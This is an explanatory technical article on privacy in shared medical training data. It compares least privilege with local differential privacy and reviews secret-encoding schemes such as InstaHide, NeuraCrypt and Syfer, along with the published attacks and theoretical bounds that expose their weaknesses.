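Least privilege limits how much the features can add to what the task label already reveals about any attribute. Stadler and colleagues proved that local differential privacy implies this limit with the same parameter. Their definition of local differential privacy uses 2^ε instead of e^ε and leaves out δ.

The proof is short. Pick any record x₀. No record can make an output z more than 2^ε times as likely as x₀ does, so

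Σ_z max_x P(Z=z | X=x) ≤ 2^ε · Σ_z P(Z=z | X=x₀) = 2^ε.

The logarithm of the left side is the maximal leakage, so the maximal leakage is at most ε. Telling the attacker the label can't raise this limit, because it can only remove records from the set over which the maximum is taken.

Stadler and colleagues also proved that a feature's gain on the task can't exceed its least-privilege parameter γ. Since the same bound applies under local differential privacy, they infer that least-privilege learning can't lose less task performance than local differential privacy does. This doesn't follow, because the two methods may not both be able to reach the bound.

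Suppose half of all patients have the diagnosis, and each X-ray looks either suspicious or clear, with its appearance matching the diagnosis 99.9% of the time. The site sends one bit to indicate how the X-ray looks. The sum above is 1 + 1 = 2, so this feature satisfies least privilege with γ = 1, and the recipient can infer the correct diagnosis for 99.9% of patients.

Under local differential privacy with ε = 1, defined here so that the limit is 2^ε, any answer can be at most twice as likely for a suspicious X-ray as for a clear one, and vice versa. The site can therefore send the true answer at most two thirds of the time, so the recipient gets the correct answer for about 67% of patients. Sending the true answer 99.9% of the time would require an ε of about 10.

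Least privilege can therefore preserve far more diagnostic accuracy at the same parameter, but its guarantee is much weaker. It limits an attacker's average success over all patients, whereas local differential privacy protects each record. The one-bit feature reveals with certainty how every X-ray looked, so an attacker who knows the diagnoses can identify each of the one in 1,000 patients whose X-ray didn't match their diagnosis. Stadler and colleagues' conclusion is better supported when a site allows very little leakage. With a parameter of 0.1, a recipient can diagnose at most 54% of these patients correctly under either definition.

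## Can a secret encoder hide the records?

Noise makes the data less useful because it hides the record from everybody, including the recipient. Some researchers have tried using a secret encoder instead. Each site draws an encoder at random from a large family, tells nobody which one it drew, and publishes the encoded records Z with their task labels Y. Anyone can train a model on them. To use the model for a new patient, the site runs that patient's record through the same encoder.

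Data collaboration analysis also keeps its compressions secret, but its sites share anchors, which one disloyal site can use to expose the others. In the schemes below, sites share only encodings and labels. Researchers call this instance encoding, or sometimes learnable encryption, though it is much weaker than encryption.

### How it differs from encryption

Good encryption makes any two patients' records look equally random to someone without the key, so nobody can train an ordinary model on the encrypted records. Homomorphic encryption gets around this by letting a computer calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In their paper on Syfer, Yala and colleagues say this takes 100 to 10,000 times as much computation as running a model normally. Esfahanizadeh and colleagues add that hospitals training one model together this way would have to trust each other with the same key.

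Standard software can train at normal speed on records encoded with a secret encoder. Training only works if a computer can tell the encodings of patients with the diagnosis from those of patients without it, so the encoding has to preserve some pattern, which an attacker can also use.

### InstaHide

Yangsibo Huang and colleagues introduced InstaHide in 2020. Its strongest version mixes two private images with four public ones, using random weights that sum to 1, and then flips the sign of each pixel value at random. It mixes the private images' labels with the same weights, so a label might be 0.3 cat and 0.2 dog. It repeats this for every pass through the training data, so each private image appears in many encodings.

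The developers published 5,000 encodings of 100 private images as a challenge. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, describe how they recovered all 100 images in under an hour:

1. They took the absolute value of every pixel. Flipping a sign turns 0.3 into −0.3 but doesn't change its size, so this step cancelled the flips.
2. They made encodings of their own and trained a network to tell whether two encodings shared a private image. It was right 91% of the time. Comparing an encoding with four others from the same image raised this to 96%, enough to sort the 5,000 encodings by private image.
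3. They read most of the mixing weights from the labels and searched for the 100 images that best explained all the encodings. Each private image was in about 100 encodings, so the other images mostly averaged out.

The recovered images looked nearly identical to the originals. (The researchers could check this because a flaw in InstaHide's random number generator gave the originals away.)

Mixing in more public images, which was meant to make InstaHide safer, helped the attack because a sum of many images behaves more like simple noise. Publishing only one encoding per image wasn't safe either. In a test with one private and three public images per encoding, an attacker who had the public collection identified all three public images in 69% of cases. The attacker could then subtract them, leaving the private image.

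InstaHide nevertheless took second place in the 2020 Bell Labs Prize. According to Carlini's *instahide disappointingly wins bell labs prize*, the developers responded that they had never intended the scheme to be bullet-proof.

### A limit on useful encodings

The attack worked because the encodings of different images were distinguishable. Carlini and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable if the encodings are useful for many tasks. Suppose people can train 100 classifiers on a hospital's encodings. Each classifier predicts an unrelated yes-or-no fact that is true of half the patients, and each is right 90% of the time. An attacker runs all 100 on one encoding and compares the answers with the facts about two candidate patients. About 90 answers will match the patient whose record was encoded and about 50 will match the other, so the attacker can tell whose record it is.

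The proof assumes that the classifiers work on encodings and that the attacker can run the encoder to make training examples. Keeping the encoder secret normally rules out the second assumption. But Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021) point out in *NeuraCrypt is not private* that the result still holds if the attacker can get the site to encode records the attacker chooses.

An encoder built for a single task can avoid the limit by sending only the label. The 2020 paper proves that this is almost the only way. If an encoder hides which of two same-label records it was given, and a model can still learn the task from its output, then someone with access to the encoder can extract an almost perfect classifier from it. So no such encoder is available for a task that nobody can yet do almost perfectly.

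Another theorem in that paper covers any way of encoding a whole dataset, including mixing records and adding noise. It applies whenever a recipient can learn a task, or the same task with its labels reversed, with 51% accuracy. An attacker can then find two datasets that differ in a single record, with the same label in both, and tell their encodings apart better than by guessing. For 1,000 records, the guaranteed advantage over guessing is only a few hundredths of a percentage point. This rules out the kind of secrecy that encryption provides, but it doesn't show that any patient is at risk. None of these theorems rules out an encoder that prevents reconstruction.

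### NeuraCrypt

*NeuraCrypt* (Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues, 2021) replaced mixing with a random neural network. Its encoder cuts a 256 × 256-pixel X-ray into 256 square patches and runs each patch through the same random layers. It then adds a random vector that depends on the patch's position, applies a final random layer, and shuffles the patches into a new order for each image. The site keeps the weights and position vectors secret. Each patch becomes 2,048 numbers, or eight per pixel, so the encoder doesn't compress the image.

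Yala and colleagues trained models to detect five conditions, using X-rays from a Boston hospital (MIMIC-CXR) and from Stanford (CheXpert). The table gives the average AUROC on test images from both hospitals.

| Training images | Original | Encoded |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| CheXpert | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Both, same encoder | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Both, separate encoders | – | 0.82 |

Encoding did not reduce accuracy here, and pooling helped even though the two hospitals used different encoders. The model could learn from the labels that two different-looking patterns meant the same disease. All the models were small, with a single transformer layer after the patch encoder, so the test doesn't show whether a stronger model would do better on the originals than on the encoded versions.

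Hospitals can't control who benefits from a public release like this. Carlini, Garg and colleagues note that an outsider with a small dataset could encode it with its own encoder, add it to the public pool, and train a better model.

### A proof about a different encoder

Yala and colleagues also proved that perfect privacy is possible, but not for the networks they used. Suppose only four X-rays are possible, A and B with the disease and C and D without it. The site secretly tosses one coin to decide whether to swap A with B, and another to decide whether to swap C with D. Someone who sees "A, disease" learns only that the original was A or B, which the label had already revealed. This works for any number of images, as long as the encoder only swaps images with the same label.

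To build this encoder, the site would need to know the correct label of every possible X-ray, in which case it wouldn't need a model. Yala and colleagues acknowledged this and said the proof doesn't extend to NeuraCrypt's random networks.

Carlini and colleagues proved in 2021 that anyone who could run such an ideal encoder with secrets of their choice could build an almost perfect classifier from two labelled X-rays, one with the disease and one without. Making the encoder is therefore no easier than making that classifier. They would encode each X-ray many times with fresh secrets and train a classifier on the results. Even if that classifier is right only 60% of the time for each label, a majority vote over 101 encodings of a new patient's X-ray, each made with a fresh secret, is right about 98% of the time.

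### From a weak signal to a full match

The NeuraCrypt team published a challenge with 14,643 chest X-rays and their encodings in random order. The task was to work out which encoding belonged to which X-ray. Within months, Carlini and colleagues had matched every one, in under six hours on a single machine. They started with a weak signal and strengthened it step by step:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
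| Decide whether an encoded patch came from a given patch | Right about 70% of the time |
| Decide whether an encoded image came from a given image | Right about 98% of the time |
| Match all images to encodings | About 2% correct |
| Undo the shuffling and match again | About 50% correct |
| Repeat | 100% correct |

In the first step, they drew random encoders from the same family, encoded many patches, and trained networks to match each encoding to its patch. The networks compared simple statistics, such as the average and spread of the values. These statistics are weak evidence for a single patch, but an X-ray has 256 patches, and together they give strong evidence for the whole image.

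Despite an accuracy of 98%, the first full matching was so poor because each encoding has 14,642 wrong candidates. If 2% of them look right, the true match is mixed in with about 290 false ones.

The researchers next used the position vectors. The encoder added the same vector to every patch at a given position, so encoded patches from the same position in different X-rays resemble each other. This let them put every image's patches in one common order, without yet knowing which position each patch came from. The few correct matches were enough to identify the positions. The researchers could then compare each patch with the one at the same position, which gave more correct matches.

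An attacker who has matched enough X-rays to their encodings can also train a copy of the secret encoder. Carlini and colleagues estimate that about 60 such pairs contain enough numbers to determine the encoder's roughly 30 million weights. They didn't need a copy to solve the challenge, but one would help an attacker identify patients from X-rays that the hospital encodes later.

### What the attacker was allowed to know

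The challenge gave the attacker every original image. The NeuraCrypt team replied that someone who already has all the originals has no reason to attack. They had designed the scheme for attackers who have only the encodings and other public X-rays, and their second challenge, which tests this case, was still unsolved. They also blamed the break on the current design's ReLU activation function.

Carlini and colleagues answered that cryptographers normally expect a scheme to survive an attacker who knows some of the originals, and that such an attacker is realistic, since anyone can have a scan at the hospital and ask for a copy. They conceded that their attack doesn't work on encodings alone. But a hospital can't take back a public release, so an attack discovered ten years later would still expose the patients.

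The hospital's critics have the better argument, although the challenge didn't test how few originals an attacker needs. Patients have copies of their own scans, employees can see many more, and some of the images may already be public. In their 2023 follow-up to NeuraCrypt, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues accept that the protection may disappear completely if the attacker's images overlap with the private ones. They advise removing any public images before encoding.

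A secret encoder also gives little protection against attribute inference. Anyone who knows S for some of the patients can use those patients as training examples, just as the recipient uses the published labels.

The NeuraCrypt team tested a weaker attacker who had no such examples. The attacker tried to imitate the secret encoder, then trained a classifier for edema (fluid in the lungs) on the imitation encodings. The classifier's AUROC was 0.84 on the imitations but only 0.52 on the real encodings. However, the imitations' squared error was over four times that of always guessing the average encoding. The test shows that this imitation failed, but it is weak evidence that better attacks would fail too.

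### Syfer

Syfer (2022), from many of the same researchers, adds trained layers to the random ones. The trained layers are public, and each site draws its own secret weights for the random layers.

During training, one network is trained to match X-rays to their encodings, with new secret weights each time. Another is trained to rebuild X-rays from the output of a single fixed encoder. The trained layers learn to make the first network fail and the second succeed. The second network stands in for the recipient, who also sees the output of only one encoder and can learn its patterns. This resembles censoring, except that the layers learn to prevent re-identification rather than to hide a named attribute.

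Yala and colleagues trained these layers on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, with images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. They measured privacy by guesswork, which would be about 10,000 for an attacker guessing blindly among 10,000 images. The AUROC is an average over four diagnoses.

| Release | Guesswork | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | – | 0.86 |
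| Syfer's design with untrained layers | 1.7 | 0.84 |
| Syfer | 8,476 | 0.78 |
| DP-Image, least noise | 5 | 0.60 |
| DP-Image, most noise | 1,379 | 0.53 |

The paper's headline guesswork of 8,411 is for a second type of attacker, and a third type needed 10,070 guesses. InstaHide and DAUnTLeSS, another scheme based on random layers, each had a guesswork of 1.

Yala and colleagues describe the model that scored 0.84 as a non-private baseline with the same architecture. It also trained on encoded images, but the encoding gave almost no protection. Random layers alone therefore lowered AUROC by 2 points, and training the layers to prevent matching lowered it by another 6.

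DP-Image compresses an image with a neural network, adds random noise to the compressed version and turns the result back into an image. Its AUROC of 0.53 is barely better than guessing, as expected with enough noise to hide a single record. Syfer looks far better in the table, but its protection depends on keeping each site's weights secret. Anyone who learned those weights could encode the candidate X-rays and match them immediately. DP-Image has no such secret to steal, because the site adds fresh noise to each image.

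### What 8,411 guesses leave open

A better attacker would need fewer guesses, so a guesswork of 8,411 is the most favourable estimate of Syfer's privacy. Yala and colleagues acknowledge that more powerful models might succeed where theirs failed.

Their own results show how far off such an estimate can be. The guesswork figures above are for encodings without labels, but a recipient needs labels to train a model. When Yala and colleagues released the true diagnosis with each encoding, guesswork fell to between 36 and 80, depending on the diagnosis. If half the patients have the diagnosis, using the labels only to rule out mismatched pairs would reduce random guessing from about 10,000 guesses to 5,000, so the labels must also have helped the attacker make sense of the encodings.

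Syfer also encodes the labels. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the site secretly chooses at random whether to leave the labels alone or swap every "yes" and "no". With the labels encoded, the measured guesswork rose to between 1,697 and 13,189.

But a coin toss has only two outcomes, so an attacker can try both. It can rank the possible pairs once as if the labels were true and once as if they were swapped, then alternate guesses between the two lists. This takes at most twice as many guesses as with true labels, or about 160 on average for the best-protected diagnosis. The measured values are much higher because of what the trained attackers failed to learn.

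Syfer's tests also exclude attackers who can get the site to encode records for them, and they measure only re-identification, not attribute inference.

### Newer schemes and proofs

Researchers are still proposing secret encoders. Ahmad, Kim and Shin (2025), in *Learnable Encryption with a Diffusion Property*, say that existing schemes don't meet cryptographic standards. They propose a scheme with two classical properties of ciphers: confusion, which obscures the link to the key, and diffusion, which spreads each part of the input across the output. They tested it on a COVID-19 dataset. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) describes a way to train a simple neural network on a remote server while hiding both the data and the finished model.

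Xiao, Suh and Devadas (2024), in *Formal Privacy Proof of Data Encoding*, report a better tradeoff between usefulness and proven protection than earlier methods of analysis gave. The reported protection is against both reconstruction of the records and attempts to detect whose data a release includes.

*Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (2023) notes that most earlier work had only run a limited set of attacks. It gives a minimum reconstruction error for every possible attacker, including one who knows the encoder. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, improved it. Let d be the number of values in a record, J a matrix describing how precisely the features reveal each direction of the record, averaged over records, and K a matrix describing how tightly general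 knowledge about such records already constrains it. With tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal, the average squared error per value is at least

- d / (tr J + tr K) according to the 2023 bound,
- (1/d) · tr[(J + K)⁻¹] according to the 2026 bound.

Suppose a record has two independent, normally distributed values, each with variance 1. The site sends the first with noise of standard deviation 0.1 and drops the second. The diagonal entries are then 100 and 0 for J, and 1 and 1 for K. The 2023 bound is 2/102, or about 0.02, which suggests that the record is easy to recover. The 2026 bound is (1/101 + 1)/2, or about 0.505, which equals the error of the best possible attacker. If the site adds no noise, the 2023 bound falls to zero, but the 2026 bound is still 0.5 because the second value isn't sent.

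These bounds assume that the attacker has the encoder, so they don't measure any protection from keeping it secret. The noise-free bound is also zero unless the encoder discards some direction of the record for every patient. NeuraCrypt produces eight numbers for every pixel, so it probably discards no direction, which would make this bound zero.

A high bound doesn't prevent attribute inference either. In the example, the attacker learns the first value almost exactly, and the error of 0.505 comes almost entirely from the second. If the first value shows whether the patient had a chest tube, the attacker learns that despite the high bound. Hwang and colleagues also derived bounds for measures closer to how people judge image similarity, but these too describe the record as a whole.
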